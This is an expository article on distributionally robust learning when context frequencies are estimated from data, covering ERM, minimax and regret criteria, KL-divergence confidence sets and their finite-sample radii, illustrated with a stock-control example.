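# Robust learning when the distribution of training contexts is unknown and estimated from data

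## What is the problem of learning from several contexts?

Robust learning from several contexts is an area of machine learning and statistics that deals with training data gathered under distinct conditions, when the exact frequency of each condition is unknown. For example, a diagnostic model may learn from the records of a dozen hospitals, and a driving system from footage shot in sun, fog and snow. Usually the only way to estimate how common a condition is is to count its examples in the data. A model trained as if those counts were exact can do well in the common conditions but badly in the rare ones, while a model trained only for the worst condition can do much worse than it could in the others. Most methods fall between these two approaches and differ mainly in which mixes of conditions they treat as possible.

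### The set-up

A context is a setting in which data is gathered, such as a hospital, a kind of weather or a group of users. Other papers use the terms group, domain, environment or source. *Robust Learning in Heterogeneous Contexts* (Osama, Zachariah and Stoica, 2022) assumes that there are finitely many contexts and that every training example has a label c identifying its context. Within a context, the examples are independent draws from a fixed distribution that the learner does not know.

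The learner has to choose a parameter θ. This may be the weights of a classifier or a single number such as a stock level. A loss function gives the cost of using θ on a particular example, and the average of that loss over everything that can happen in context c is the conditional risk, R_c(θ). The context distribution p gives the probability p(c) of each context. Put together, these make the overall risk, a weighted sum:

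R(θ; p) = Σ_c p(c) R_c(θ)

If the learner knew p and the conditional risks, it would only have to solve an optimisation problem. In practice it knows neither and must estimate both. If n_c of the n training examples came from context c, the average loss over those n_c examples estimates R_c(θ), and the share p̂(c) = n_c/n estimates p(c). Empirical risk minimisation (ERM), the standard way to train a model, puts both estimates into the formula and picks the θ that gives the lowest result.

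The n_c in the weight cancels the n_c in the average, so ERM minimises the mean loss over the pooled dataset. Anyone who pools data from several sources and trains on the average loss has therefore chosen a weight for each source, even if unintentionally. Both estimates contain error, and Osama and colleagues concentrate on the error in p̂.

### A stock-control example

Their running example is a shop that must decide how many units θ to keep in stock. Each unit costs x to buy and sells for a price r, and customers want y units in total. The loss is cost minus revenue,

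θx − r·min(θ, y),

so a negative loss is a profit. The minimum is there because the shop can sell neither more than it has nor more than people want. Cost and demand behave differently in two contexts, for instance sunny and rainy weather, and the shop's records hold 90 samples from one context and 10 from the other.

Osama and colleagues then compute the overall risk under two mixes, (0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.8). The best stock level differs between the two, even though the contexts themselves are unchanged. One more unit of stock costs x and brings in r only if demand exceeds the stock. The best level is therefore the one at which the probability of demand exceeding stock equals the average unit cost divided by the price. Both the probability and the average cost are taken over the mix of contexts.

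A made-up example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a kiosk sells soup at 10 a portion, pays 5 for each portion and throws away the leftovers. Demand is spread evenly between 0 and 20 portions on sunny days and between 0 and 100 on rainy ones. The best stock is 10 portions for a sunny day and 50 for a rainy day. If the owner must fix the same stock for every day in advance, the best choice is about 11 when 90% of days are sunny, and 37.5 when 80% are rainy. If the owner stocks 11 and 80% of days turn out to be rainy, the kiosk earns about 44 a day on average, whereas a stock of 37.5 would have earned about 76.

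### Why ERM can neglect a rare context

With weights of 0.9 on sunny days and 0.1 on rainy days, the kiosk stocks 11 portions under ERM. That earns roughly 49 on a rainy day, when 50 portions would have earned 125. If nine days in ten are sunny, this is the correct decision, because a large stock would lose far more on sunny days than it gained on rainy ones. Neglecting a rare context is a mistake when the weights are wrong. Even when they are right, it can be objectionable if somebody cares about the rare context for its own sake, as the patients of a small hospital presumably do.

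The weights can easily be wrong. The share n_c/n is an unbiased estimate of p(c), so it would average out to the true value over many datasets, but the learner has only one. If a context makes up 5% of the population, a sample of 100 will contain three or fewer examples of it about one time in four, which lowers its weight by at least two fifths. Osama and colleagues point out that when there are many contexts, ERM can easily give too little weight to the more difficult ones and so perform poorly in the worst context. A wrong weight does the most harm where the conditional risk depends steeply on θ, and almost none where every θ does about equally well.

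### Why guarding against the worst context can be too cautious

One remedy is to ignore the frequencies and choose the θ whose highest conditional risk is lowest. This minimax rule needs no estimate of p, so errors in p̂ cannot affect it.

The minimax rule can serve the kiosk owner badly when sunny days are rare. No stock level earns more than 25 on an average sunny day, while even 10 portions earn 45 on a rainy one. Sunny days are therefore the worst context, and the rule picks the best stock for them, 10 portions, whatever the climate. In a town where 99 days in 100 are rainy, the owner would earn about 45 a day instead of 122.

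Osama and colleagues name two drawbacks of the minimax rule, and the kiosk example has both: the rule can put too much emphasis on very improbable contexts, and it ignores how far a different θ could reduce the risk in the others. They also describe a classification task in which one context has a high error rate that no θ can improve. The minimax rule may concentrate on that context and neglect others where a better θ would substantially reduce the risk. The rule does not necessarily favour rare contexts. In one version of their stock example, with 20 samples, ERM and minimax both gave overwhelming weight to the common context. Calling the rule "cautious" is therefore slightly misleading, because it guards against a high level of risk, and in that example the avoidable losses were not where the risk was highest.

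### Wald, Savage and Scarf

The newer methods build on ideas from the statistician Abraham Wald, including the minimax rule. In *Statistical Decision Functions*, Wald (1950) considered a decision maker who faces several possible true states of the world, which correspond to contexts here. He thought it generally reasonable to minimise the maximum risk when the states have no probabilities or the experimenter does not know them. He also defined a "least favorable" distribution, the probabilities that make the risk of even the best decision as high as possible. In robust learning, the term usually means the weights on the contexts under which a given model does worst.

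*Comprehensive OOS Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms with Statistical Decision Theory* (2024) recounts that Leonard Savage proposed a different criterion in a 1951 review of Wald's book. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1972, first published in 1954), Savage measures a decision by how far it falls short of the best decision available to someone who knew the true state, and recommends making the largest possible shortfall small. This shortfall is now called "regret", though Savage called it "loss" and thought "regret" too charged with emotion. A kiosk with 10 portions has no regret on sunny days and a regret of 80 on rainy ones, so the rainy days now count. Regret within a context c is the context excess risk, which is R_c(θ) minus the lowest risk that any θ reaches in c.

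Savage later abandoned the rule. In the preface to the second edition, he listed minimax rules among the ill-founded devices of the statistics of his day and argued for personal probabilities instead. A learner could follow that advice and put a prior distribution on p. But *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) points out that people often cannot state a prior they believe in, that statisticians have not agreed on a default one, and that the choice of prior affects the decision.

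The economist Herbert Scarf supplied the remaining idea in the late 1950s, and for a stock problem, as it happens. Scarf's shopkeeper knows the mean μ and the variance σ² of demand and nothing else about it, and chooses the order that does best under the worst demand distribution with that mean and variance. *Robust knapsack ordering for a partially-informed newsvendor with budget constraint* (2023) restates the argument in formulas. With q units in stock, expected unmet demand cannot exceed

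½(√(σ² + (μ − q)²) + μ − q),

whatever the shape of the distribution, and the shopkeeper minimises the cost computed from that bound. The answer is to order more than the mean if a missed sale costs more than an unsold unit, and less than the mean in the opposite case.

Scarf restricted the worst case to distributions that fit what the shopkeeper knows. This approach is now called distributionally robust optimisation (DRO), and the set of admitted distributions is called the ambiguity set. Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain why a set like Scarf's became unsatisfactory once data was plentiful. Very different distributions can share a mean and a variance, so the set always includes some that ample data would rule out. From 2013 on, researchers turned to sets of all distributions within a certain radius of a reference distribution, typically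 the empirical one.

The size of the set determines how strongly the learner guards against the worst case. Rahimian and Mehrotra (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, note that a set containing only the true distribution gives ordinary optimisation of the expected cost, while a set containing every distribution gives pure worst-case optimisation. The same holds for mixes of contexts. If the set contains only p̂, the learner is doing ERM. If it contains every possible p, the worst mix puts all its weight on the worst context, because a weighted average never exceeds its largest term, so the learner is using Wald's worst-case criterion. Osama and colleagues combine Savage's excess risk with a set like Scarf's, and use the data and a chosen confidence level to determine its size.

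### Four ways in which deployment can differ from the estimate

The size of the set should depend on why the mix of contexts at deployment might differ from p̂, because different reasons call for different protection.

Sampling error is the mildest case. The model is used under the same p that produced the training data, and p̂ is off only because the sample was finite, so more data fixes the problem. For example, the kiosk's location and climate stay the same, but the owner's hundred days of records happen to include too few wet days.

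In a mixture shift, p changes while the distribution of data within each context stays the same, as when the kiosk moves to a rainier town. More data from the old town does not help, since it only improves the estimate of the old town's mix. It can even harm a method whose ambiguity set shrinks around p̂ as the sample grows, because a smaller set protects against fewer mixes.

An experiment by Osama and colleagues shows how much this difference matters. They simulated a stock problem with ten contexts and 400 samples, in which one context had a probability of 0.70 and the other nine shared the rest equally. Under the original mix, ERM had an averaged excess risk (the context excess risks weighted by p) of about 23, slightly better than the minimax rule's 25. When they tested each model on the mix that was worst for it, the averaged excess risk rose to about 105 for ERM and about 80 for minimax.

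Deployment may also bring contexts that are absent from the training data, such as snow at the kiosk when the records contain no snowy days. A context may be missing by chance, since one with a probability of 1% is absent from a sample of 100 about 37% of the time. It may also be new, like a hospital that opened last month. Either way, the learner has no estimate of R_c(θ) for the missing context, and reweighting the old contexts helps only if the missing one resembles a mixture of them. The derivation in Osama and colleagues assumes at least one sample from every context.

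Finally, the data within a context can change. For example, it might rain as often as before, but demand on rainy days halves because a rival opens across the street. Even if p̂ is exactly right, the model would be wrong, because the conditional risks it was trained on no longer hold. An ambiguity set over p doesn't help, because it contains only different weightings of the same outdated risks. Protecting against this change would require an ambiguity set over the data distribution itself, which is closer to Scarf's set of demand distributions.

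A method built for one of these differences may not cover the others. If a set contains the true mix of weather in one town with 99% confidence, that guarantee does not extend to the next town, to snow or to a rival kiosk. *Econometrics For Decision Making* observes that research on robust decisions tends to start from a model, widen it to a neighbourhood and then treat the widened model as correct, often without stating whether the neighbourhood includes everything the researchers consider possible.

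## How far can the estimated context frequencies be from the true ones?

A learner can estimate the likely size of the sampling error from the counts. If the n samples are independent draws from p, then p̂ is unlikely to be far from p, and the learner can put every distribution within a suitable radius of p̂ into a confidence set. This set contains the true p with probability at least β, which the learner chooses. Osama and colleagues set β to 99% in their experiments. The radius is hard to choose. For ten contexts and 400 samples, their formula gives a radius six times as large as a standard large-sample approximation.

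### KL divergence

To build the set, the learner needs a measure of how far a candidate distribution p′ is from p̂. Osama and colleagues use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

D(p̂‖p′) = Σ_c p̂(c) · log₂( p̂(c) / p′(c) )

A context with p̂(c) = 0 adds nothing to the sum. The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise. Logarithms to base 2 give the divergence in bits. Most of the statistical literature uses natural logarithms, which give it in nats, each equal to about 1.44 bits.

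The divergence measures how much better p̂ fits the data than p′ does. The n observed samples are 2^(n·D(p̂‖p′)) times as probable under p̂ as under p′. The kiosk's records cover 90 sunny days and 10 rainy ones, so the probability of rain is 10% under p̂. If it is 20% under p′, the divergence is 0.053 bits. Over 100 days that comes to 5.3 bits, so the records are 2^5.3, or about 39, times as probable under p̂ as under p′.

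The confidence set consists of every distribution p′ with D(p̂‖p′) ≤ ε. These are the distributions under which the observed samples are at most 2^(nε) times less probable than under p̂.

### The method-of-types radius

The radius ε must be large enough that D(p̂‖p) exceeds it with probability at most 1 − β. Osama and colleagues obtain such a radius from the method of types, a counting argument from information theory in which a sample's "type" is its empirical frequencies.

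Let k be the number of contexts, and let q be one particular set of frequencies that the sample might show. Under the true p, any given sequence of samples with frequencies q has probability Π_c p(c)^(n·q(c)). If q were the true distribution, the same sequence would have probability Π_c q(c)^(n·q(c)). Dividing the first number by the second gives 2^(−n·D(q‖p)). This ratio is the same for every sequence with frequencies q, so it also holds for the total probability of all of them. Under q that total cannot exceed 1, and therefore

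P(p̂ = q) ≤ 2^(−n·D(q‖p)).

It remains to count the possible frequencies. Each of the k counts is a whole number between 0 and n, so there are at most (n+1)^k combinations. Adding up the probabilities of all the combinations that lie farther than ε from p gives

P(D(p̂‖p) > ε) ≤ (n+1)^k · 2^(−nε).

Setting the right-hand side equal to 1 − β and taking logarithms produces the radius:

ε = (k·log₂(n+1) − log₂(1−β)) / n

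For ten contexts, 400 samples and β = 0.99, this is (86.5 + 6.6)/400, or 0.233 bits.

The argument is simple and holds for every p and every n, but it gives a much larger radius than necessary. The counts have to add up to n, so the exact number of combinations is the binomial coefficient C(n+k−1, k−1), which is about 8 × 10¹⁷ in this example, whereas (n+1)^k is about 10²⁶. Using the exact number lowers the radius to 0.165 bits. The radius is also too large because the argument replaces by 1 the probability that a sample of 400 drawn from q has exactly the frequencies q, which is very small.

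The confidence level β also has little effect on the radius over the range people normally choose. Only 6.6 of the 93.1 bits in the formula's numerator depend on it, so lowering β from 99% to 50% would shrink the radius only from 0.233 to 0.219. Within this range, the radius depends almost entirely on the number of contexts and the number of samples. Osama and colleagues describe the confidence level as controlling the size of the set, and the radius does go to infinity as β approaches 100%.

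### Sharper bounds

Later work in information theory has reduced both kinds of waste. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2019) replaced the number of combinations with a smaller factor, roughly the square root of that number when there are many more samples than contexts. The proof starts from two contexts, for which a good bound was already known, and adds the others one at a time.

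With two contexts the factor is just 2, and no smaller constant would work for every p and every ε. For the kiosk with 100 days of records, the formula of Osama and colleagues gives a radius of 0.200 bits, and the resulting set includes climates with up to 32% rainy days. The two-context bound reduces the radius to 0.076 bits and the limit to 22%. For ten contexts and 400 samples, the general bound of Mardia and colleagues gives a radius of 0.094 bits.

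Agrawal (2020), in *Finite-Sample Concentration of the Multinomial in Relative Entropy*, avoided counting combinations altogether. The proof works with the average value of e^(t·D), where D stands for D(p̂‖p) in nats and t is a number between 0 and n. Drawing one of k contexts amounts to answering at most k − 1 yes-or-no questions: is it the first context, if not, is it the second, and so on. Each question multiplies the average by at most 1/(1 − t/n). Markov's inequality then turns the average into a bound on the probability of a large divergence,

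P(D ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−tε) · (1 − t/n)^(−(k−1)),

and the best choice of t gives

P(D ≥ ε) ≤ e^(−nε) · (e·n·ε/(k−1))^(k−1), for ε > (k−1)/n.

A computer can quickly find the radius by setting the right-hand side to 1 − β, though no simple formula gives it. In the ten-context case, the radius is 0.0535 nats, or 0.077 bits, a third of the original radius. In *Chernoff-type Concentration of Empirical Probabilities in Relative Entropy*, Guo and Richardson (2021) derived a bound that is always tighter than Agrawal's, but here it only reduces the radius to about 0.076 bits.

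Agrawal's bound improves more on the method of types as the amount of data grows. For a fixed number of contexts and confidence level, its radius ε is proportional to 1/n. The method-of-types radius falls more slowly because its numerator contains log₂(n+1).

The smallest radius in common use comes from an approximation. As n grows with the number of contexts fixed, the distribution of 2n·D(p̂‖p), in nats, approaches a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom, a result known as Wilks' theorem. The radius is therefore

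ε = χ²(k−1, β) / (2n) nats,

where χ²(k−1, β) is the value that such a variable stays below with probability β. For nine degrees of freedom and 99% this value is 21.67, so the radius is 0.027 nats, or 0.039 bits. Love and Bayraksan, in *Phi-Divergence Constrained Ambiguous Stochastic Programs*, trace its use in robust optimisation to a 2013 paper by Aharon Ben-Tal and colleagues, and Jin, Laeven and den Hertog (2025), in *Robust Optimization of Rank-Dependent Models with Uncertain Probabilities*, describe the same recipe.

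The table compares the radii for ten contexts, 400 samples and β = 0.99. Its last two columns give the highest weight that a distribution in the set can put on a single rare context.

| Basis of the radius | Radius in bits | Context with 13 of the 400 samples | Listed context with no samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method of types, formula of Osama and colleagues | 0.233 | 23.4% | 14.9% |
| Method of types, exact number of combinations | 0.165 | 19.0% | 10.8% |
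| Mardia and colleagues | 0.094 | 13.8% | 6.3% |
| Agrawal | 0.077 | 12.5% | 5.2% |
| Guo and Richardson | 0.076 | 12.4% | 5.1% |
| Chi-square approximation | 0.039 | 9.1% | 2.7% |

The chi-square radius has no guarantee at any particular sample size. Guo and Richardson warn that the approximation is unlikely to be accurate when the number of contexts is comparable to the number of samples. In the ten-context case it is probably close, since the expected count is about 13 samples even for each rare context, and the usual small-sample correction would raise the radius by only about 1%. If the approximation is close, Agrawal's radius is about twice as large as it needs to be and the original one about six times. A learner who needs a proven guarantee should use one of the finite-sample bounds from 2019 or later. There is little reason to keep the original formula except that it is short.

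### What the radii mean for a rare context

The third column of the table describes one of the nine rare contexts in the simulated stock problem of Osama and colleagues, each with a probability of about 3.3%. A typical sample of 400 contains 13 examples of such a context, a share of 3.25%. To find the highest weight w that the set allows it, the learner raises its weight and shrinks all the others in proportion, because that adds the least divergence. The limit is the w above p̂(c) that solves

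p̂(c)·log₂( p̂(c)/w ) + (1−p̂(c))·log₂( (1−p̂(c))/(1−w) ) = ε.

At the original radius, w is 23.4%, about seven times the context's share of the data. A true frequency that high is very implausible given 13 examples in 400. At this radius, the set includes distributions under which the observed samples are 10²⁸ times less probable than under p̂. The factor is about two billion with Agrawal's radius and about 50,000 with the chi-square radius.

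If the learner cared about this context alone, a standard 99% interval for a single proportion (Wilson's) would run from 1.6% to 6.4%, with an upper end below the chi-square limit of 9.1%. The confidence set is wider because it has to cover the frequencies of all ten contexts at once. Training then searches the set for the worst combination of frequencies. A learner who wants a valid bound only on the risk of one model may need less than full coverage of p.

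More data narrows the limits, but slowly. With 4,000 samples in the same proportions, the highest weight for the rare context would fall from 23.4% to 8.4% under the original formula, and from 9.1% to 4.7% under the chi-square approximation.

When there are very many contexts, the confidence level β has much less influence on the radius, even under the chi-square approximation. Raising β from 90% to 99% enlarges that radius by almost half with ten contexts, but by less than 5% with 1,000. This is because the divergence is a sum of many small errors, whose random variations largely cancel out. Agrawal (2022), in *Finite-sample concentration of the empirical relative entropy around its mean*, proved a version of this for finite samples, confirming a conjecture by Mardia and colleagues. With plenty of samples per context, the mean divergence is about (k−1)/(2n) nats. With a thousand contexts,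 the divergence between p̂ and the true p is therefore almost certainly close to that value, and a set with a much smaller radius would almost certainly exclude p.

### Why the order of the two distributions matters

KL divergence is not symmetric. In the kiosk example, where rainy days make up 10% of the records and 20% of the candidate distribution, D(p̂‖p′) is 0.053 bits and D(p′‖p̂) is 0.064. The difference is modest when both distributions give every context substantial probability, but when only one of them gives some context zero probability, the divergence is infinite in one direction and finite in the other.

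Suppose the kiosk owner lists snow as a possible kind of weather but has no snowy days in the records. In D(p̂‖p′), snow adds nothing to the sum. Giving it weight w multiplies the other contexts' weights by 1 − w, so the divergence is −log₂(1−w). Snow can therefore have any weight in the set up to 1 − 2^(−ε), or 14.9% at a radius of 0.233 bits. In D(p′‖p̂), any positive weight on snow means dividing by zero, so the divergence is infinite and a set built with that order excludes snow, however large its radius.

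If a context appears in the data, D(p̂‖p′) is infinite whenever p′ gives it no weight, so a set defined by D(p̂‖p′) never drops it. With D(p′‖p̂), removing the context with 13 samples adds only 0.048 bits. A set defined by D(p′‖p̂) with Agrawal's radius of 0.077 bits would therefore include distributions that give this context no weight.

Love and Bayraksan built a classification of divergences on these two behaviours. A divergence can "pop" a scenario if the set may give positive weight to something with no samples, and it can "suppress" a scenario if the set may give zero weight to something that the data contain. They consider divergences of the form Σ_c p̂(c)·φ(p′(c)/p̂(c)), where φ is a convex function with φ(1) = 0. The behaviour of φ at its two extremes settles the matter:

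- If φ(t) stays finite as t falls to zero, the divergence can suppress.
- If φ(t)/t stays finite as t grows without limit, it can pop.

Total variation and the Hellinger distance can both pop contexts (let p′ give positive probability to a context that has zero probability under p̂) and suppress them (let p′ give zero probability to a context that has positive probability under p̂). D(p̂‖p′) can only pop, and D(p′‖p̂) can only suppress. The J-divergence, the sum of these two KL divergences, can do neither.

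Love and Bayraksan use "Kullback–Leibler divergence" for D(p′‖p̂) and call D(p̂‖p′) the "Burg entropy", though they acknowledge that several other authors call the second quantity the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Their table lists KL divergence as unable to pop scenarios, meaning it cannot give positive probability to a scenario whose estimated probability is zero. That result does not apply to the set of Osama and colleagues, which uses D(p̂‖p′) and can pop scenarios.

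They advise avoiding suppression when the scenarios come from high-quality observations, and considering it when the sampling was poor or the scenarios came from opinion. *Robust identification of drive-by sensing ride-hailing market with Points of Interest monitoring* (2026), which studies how many taxis should carry sensors when demand for rides is uncertain, gives similar advice about popping. It recommends popping when expert opinion or surveys point to plausible scenarios missing from the measurements, and advises against it otherwise. The study uses a KL divergence because this divergence rules out popping.

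For contexts, this reasoning usually favours a divergence that can pop, meaning one that can give positive weight to a context with an estimated frequency of zero. A context is on the list because somebody believed it existed, and that belief is the kind of outside evidence the advice refers to. The weight alone is not enough to train on, because the context's conditional risk is still unknown.

Coverage is a more basic reason to prefer D(p̂‖p′). If a context has a true probability of 1%, a sample of 400 misses it about 1.8% of the time, and D(p‖p̂) is then infinite. A set built with the reversed order therefore excludes p more often than the permitted 1% of the time, whatever its finite radius. Jin and colleagues remark in a footnote that D(p̂‖p) may be the more natural order statistically, but that the reversed order is more common in robust optimisation and both have the same chi-square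 limit. That limit doesn't help here, because it describes samples so large that every context has appeared many times, when the order hardly matters.

*Welfare at Risk* (Lambros and Melo, 2026) still uses the reversed order. It bounds the harm that a policy may do to the people worst affected by it, allowing for error in the estimated mix of personal characteristics. The set excludes any distribution that puts weight on characteristics absent from the estimate. Yet one reason the paper gives for robustness is that the policy's target population may differ from the population studied. The bound can cover a target population with more pensioners than the study had, but if the study had no pensioners, it can't cover a population that includes them.

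Guo and Richardson give an example with a much larger list of categories, based on two years of butterfly trapping in Malaya that the naturalist Alexander Steven Corbet reported in the 1940s. They treat each of the 435 species Corbet caught as a category and group all other species into one more, which has no samples. From a sample size of 2,029 and a confidence level of 95%, they conclude that the unseen species could account for up to 21.1% of all butterflies. This matches the formula above, since the radius is 0.237 nats and 1 − e^(−0.237) is 21.1%. However, the bound assumes a list fixed before sampling, and Corbet's catch determined this one. The figure is therefore better as an illustration of how much probability the set allows for a category with no samples than as a strict 95% limit.

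### Total variation and credible sets

Total variation, half the sum of the absolute differences between two distributions, is easier to picture than KL divergence. Mardia and colleagues restate a bound from 2003 by Tsachy Weissman and co-workers. In its simplest form,

P(Σ_c |p̂(c) − p(c)| ≥ δ) ≤ (2^k − 2) · e^(−nδ²/2).

For ten contexts, 400 samples and 99% confidence, δ is 0.24, so the radius in total variation is 0.12. Any context's weight may then rise or fall by up to 12 percentage points, provided the other weights offset the change. The context with 13 samples could have any weight from zero to 15.3%, and a context with 70% of the samples could have a weight between 58% and 82%.

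Sampling error depends on a context's probability. The standard error of the estimated frequency is about 2.3 percentage points for a context with a probability of 70% but only 0.9 points for one with a probability of 3.3%. A total-variation set gives both the same allowance. With Agrawal's radius, the KL set is slightly wider than the total-variation set for the common context, ranging from 54% to 83%, and narrower for the rare one, whose probability can rise to at most 12.5% and never reaches zero. Since rare contexts are usually the reason for wanting robustness, KL divergence fits the problem better.

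A Bayesian approach starts with a prior distribution over p, updates it with the counts and takes a region that holds 99% of the posterior probability, called a credible set. If the prior treats all mixes of ten contexts as equally likely, the frequency of a context with no samples in 400 has a 99% upper limit of 1.1%. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice, lowers the limit to about 0.8%. Both figures are well below those in the table, partly because they concern one context rather than ten at once. The 99% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. Unlike the finite-sample KL sets, a credible set is not guaranteed to contain p in 99% of samples for every possible p. With plenty of data in every context, the counts outweigh the prior and the credible set comes close to the chi-square region.

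### What the counts must satisfy

All these radii assume that the n context labels are independent draws from one fixed p. Real datasets often violate this assumption, and nothing in the formulas shows when they do.

The clearest violation occurs when the data collector fixes the counts. Suppose a researcher asks each of ten hospitals for 40 scans. Then p̂ is 10% for every hospital, however many patients it treats, so the counts carry no information about p. A program would still compute a radius of 0.233 bits from them, and the resulting set could easily miss the true p. The scans remain useful for estimating the conditional risks, but the frequencies have to come from elsewhere, such as admission records or a new random sample of cases, which would need to record only the hospital for each case. If the collector deliberately oversampled rare cases at known rates, the learner can correct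 the counts for those rates, but the radii above no longer apply without adjustment.

Dependence within batches is harder to notice. Suppose 400 video frames for a driving system come from 40 trips, with ten frames from each, and the weather doesn't change during a trip. The trips are the independent draws, so the ten frames from a foggy trip count as one observation of fog, and the right sample size is 40. Agrawal's radius is then ten times as large, at 0.77 bits. If one of the 40 trips was foggy, the set allows fog a weight of up to 48%. Treating the frames as 400 independent samples would have put the limit at 11%.

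Unequal batch sizes make this worse. If the batches have sizes m₁, m₂, …, then p̂ has the same variance as it would with (Σmᵢ)²/Σmᵢ² independent draws, as long as a batch's size is independent of its context. If one long trip supplied half of the 400 frames and 39 short trips shared the rest, the effective sample size would be about four.

Data gathered over time fall between these cases, because the context of one sample influences the next but does not determine it. If the kiosk's weather is either sunny or rainy, with a correlation of 0.5 between consecutive days, 400 days of records estimate the share of rainy days about as precisely as 133 independent days would. A learner can estimate the correlation and reduce n accordingly, but this adjustment is rough because the proofs of the bounds assume independence.

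Li, Sutter and Kuhn (2021), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Markovian Data*, model the dependence directly by assuming that the contexts follow a Markov chain, in which the probability of the next context depends only on the current one. They estimate the transition probabilities by counting consecutive pairs of contexts, such as sun followed by rain. For each current context, they compute the KL divergence between the estimated probabilities of the next context and those of a candidate chain. They then average these divergences over the current contexts, weighted by their estimated frequencies. If the samples are independent, this measure reduces to the ordinary KL divergence D(p̂‖p′), with the estimate in the first position.

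Their method needs only one continuous run of data. It guarantees that the probability of the true expected cost of a decision exceeding the worst cost predicted from the set falls at least as fast as e^(−rT) in the long run, where r is the radius and T the number of samples. This guarantee does not directly establish coverage of p, and because it describes large samples, a learner cannot use it to set a 99% level for 400 days of records. Dependence also adds unknowns, since ten contexts have nine free probabilities if draws are independent and 90 if they follow a Markov chain. The set is also not convex, so Li and colleagues had to design a special algorithm to search it, which finds a stationary point but not necessarily the worst distribution in the set.

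## Should the learner minimise its risk or its excess over the best achievable risk?

A learner that guards against every mix of contexts in a confidence set must still choose whether to minimise its worst-case risk or its worst-case excess risk, the part of the risk that a better θ would have avoided. If it knew p, it would not have to choose. As Osama and colleagues note, the θ with the lowest average excess risk under a given p also has the lowest risk, because the lowest achievable risks don't depend on θ. But when the learner takes the worst case over several mixes, the amount subtracted from the risk varies from mix to mix, so the two objectives can lead to very different models.

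### How a noisy context can take over

Suppose a model f predicts an outcome Y from inputs X, with squared error as the loss. In context c, the outcome equals the best possible prediction f_c(X) plus noise with variance σ_c². The conditional risk is then

R_c(f) = E_c[(f(X) − f_c(X))²] + σ_c².

Training can reduce only the first term, so a context with a large enough σ_c² dominates the worst-case risk, as the context with the irreducible error rate did in the earlier classification example. *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests* (Freni, Fries and colleagues, 2025) points out that subtracting the lowest achievable risk removes σ_c² exactly, provided the model class contains every f_c. The model with the lowest worst-case regret then does not depend on the noise levels.

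*Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) gives an example in which the learner has to estimate a mean that differs between two contexts. In the constant context, every observation is 0.1. In the coin-flip context, an observation is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the mean is 0.5. The learner may choose only between the estimates 0.3 and 0.6.

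An estimate m has a risk of (m − 0.1)² in the constant context and 0.25 + (m − 0.5)² in the coin-flip context, where the 0.25 is noise that no estimate can remove.

| | Estimate 0.3 | Estimate 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk, constant context | 0.04 | 0.25 |
| Risk, coin-flip context | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Highest risk | 0.29 | 0.26 |
| Regret, constant context | 0 | 0.21 |
| Regret, coin-flip context | 0.03 | 0 |
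| Highest regret | 0.03 | 0.21 |

A learner that minimises its worst-case risk chooses 0.6. Compared with 0.3, this lowers its risk by 0.03 in the coin-flip context but raises it by 0.21 in the constant one. A learner that minimises its worst-case regret chooses 0.3, whose risk is never more than 0.03 above that of 0.6.

If the learner could choose any number, minimising the worst-case risk would lead it to choose 0.5, the mean of the coin-flip context, ignoring the constant context. Mo, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Sub-populations*, work out when this happens in linear regression. Group DRO, the usual name in machine learning for minimising the highest risk among the contexts, returns the best model for one noisy context whenever that model's risk there is at least as high as its risk in every other context. Minimising the worst-case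 regret returns the best model for one context only if all the contexts have the same best model.

### When the regret choice looks worse

Agarwal and Zhang also give an example in which they think the model with the lowest worst-case risk is arguably the right choice. It has two contexts, A and B, three models, and a very small positive number ε.

| Model | Risk in A | Risk in B | Highest risk | Highest regret |
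|---|---|---|---|---|
| f₁ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.6 |
| f₂ | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| f₃ | 0.5 + ε | 0.4 | 0.5 + ε | 0.5 + ε |

Minimising the worst-case regret selects f₂, and minimising the worst-case risk selects f₃. Most people would presumably prefer f₃, since it is 0.5 better than f₂ in context B and only ε worse in context A.

The regret rule's choice depends on f₁, even though neither rule selects it. Because f₁ has zero risk in context A, f₂ and f₃ both have high regret there, and the tiny difference between them decides which one the rule selects. If the learner removes f₁ from the list, the lowest achievable risk in A becomes 0.5. The highest regret of f₃ then falls to ε while that of f₂ stays at 0.5, so the regret rule switches to f₃. The worst-case-risk rule chooses f₃ with or without f₁.

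A rule is hard to defend as a general principle if its choice between two models depends on a third that it would never use. Agarwal and Zhang suggest that this can happen in practice when the best models differ greatly between contexts, possibly because of overfitting. A flexible model that has memorised a context's few examples will appear to have almost no risk there, and the learner will then try to achieve an improvement that isn't possible.

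### What a finite sample can guarantee

Their main theorem concerns a learner with n training examples from a single distribution. At deployment, each kind of example z becomes w(z) times as common, and the learner has a list of the weightings w that might apply. When only the mix of contexts changes, from p to q, the weight of an example from context c is q(c)/p(c). Let f̂ be the model with the lowest worst-case regret on the training data. In simplified form, the theorem states that with high probability

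max_w Regret_w(f̂) ≤ min_f max_w Regret_w(f) + O(B/√n),

where B is the largest weight that any example can receive. The loss has to lie between 0 and 1 and must not jump when the prediction changes slightly (it is Lipschitz continuous). The list of weightings must be finite. The constant hidden in the O grows with the complexity of the model class and with the logarithm of the number of weightings.

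The regret bound guarantees small regret under every distribution only if some model in the class achieves it. Otherwise, it guarantees a worst-case regret close to the smallest that any model in the class can achieve. The corresponding bound for worst-case risk is weaker when noise levels differ. For Gaussian data with the same mean and different variances, the regret bound limits the risk under each distribution to that distribution's own variance plus the sampling term. The worst-case risk bound limits it only to the largest variance plus the same term.

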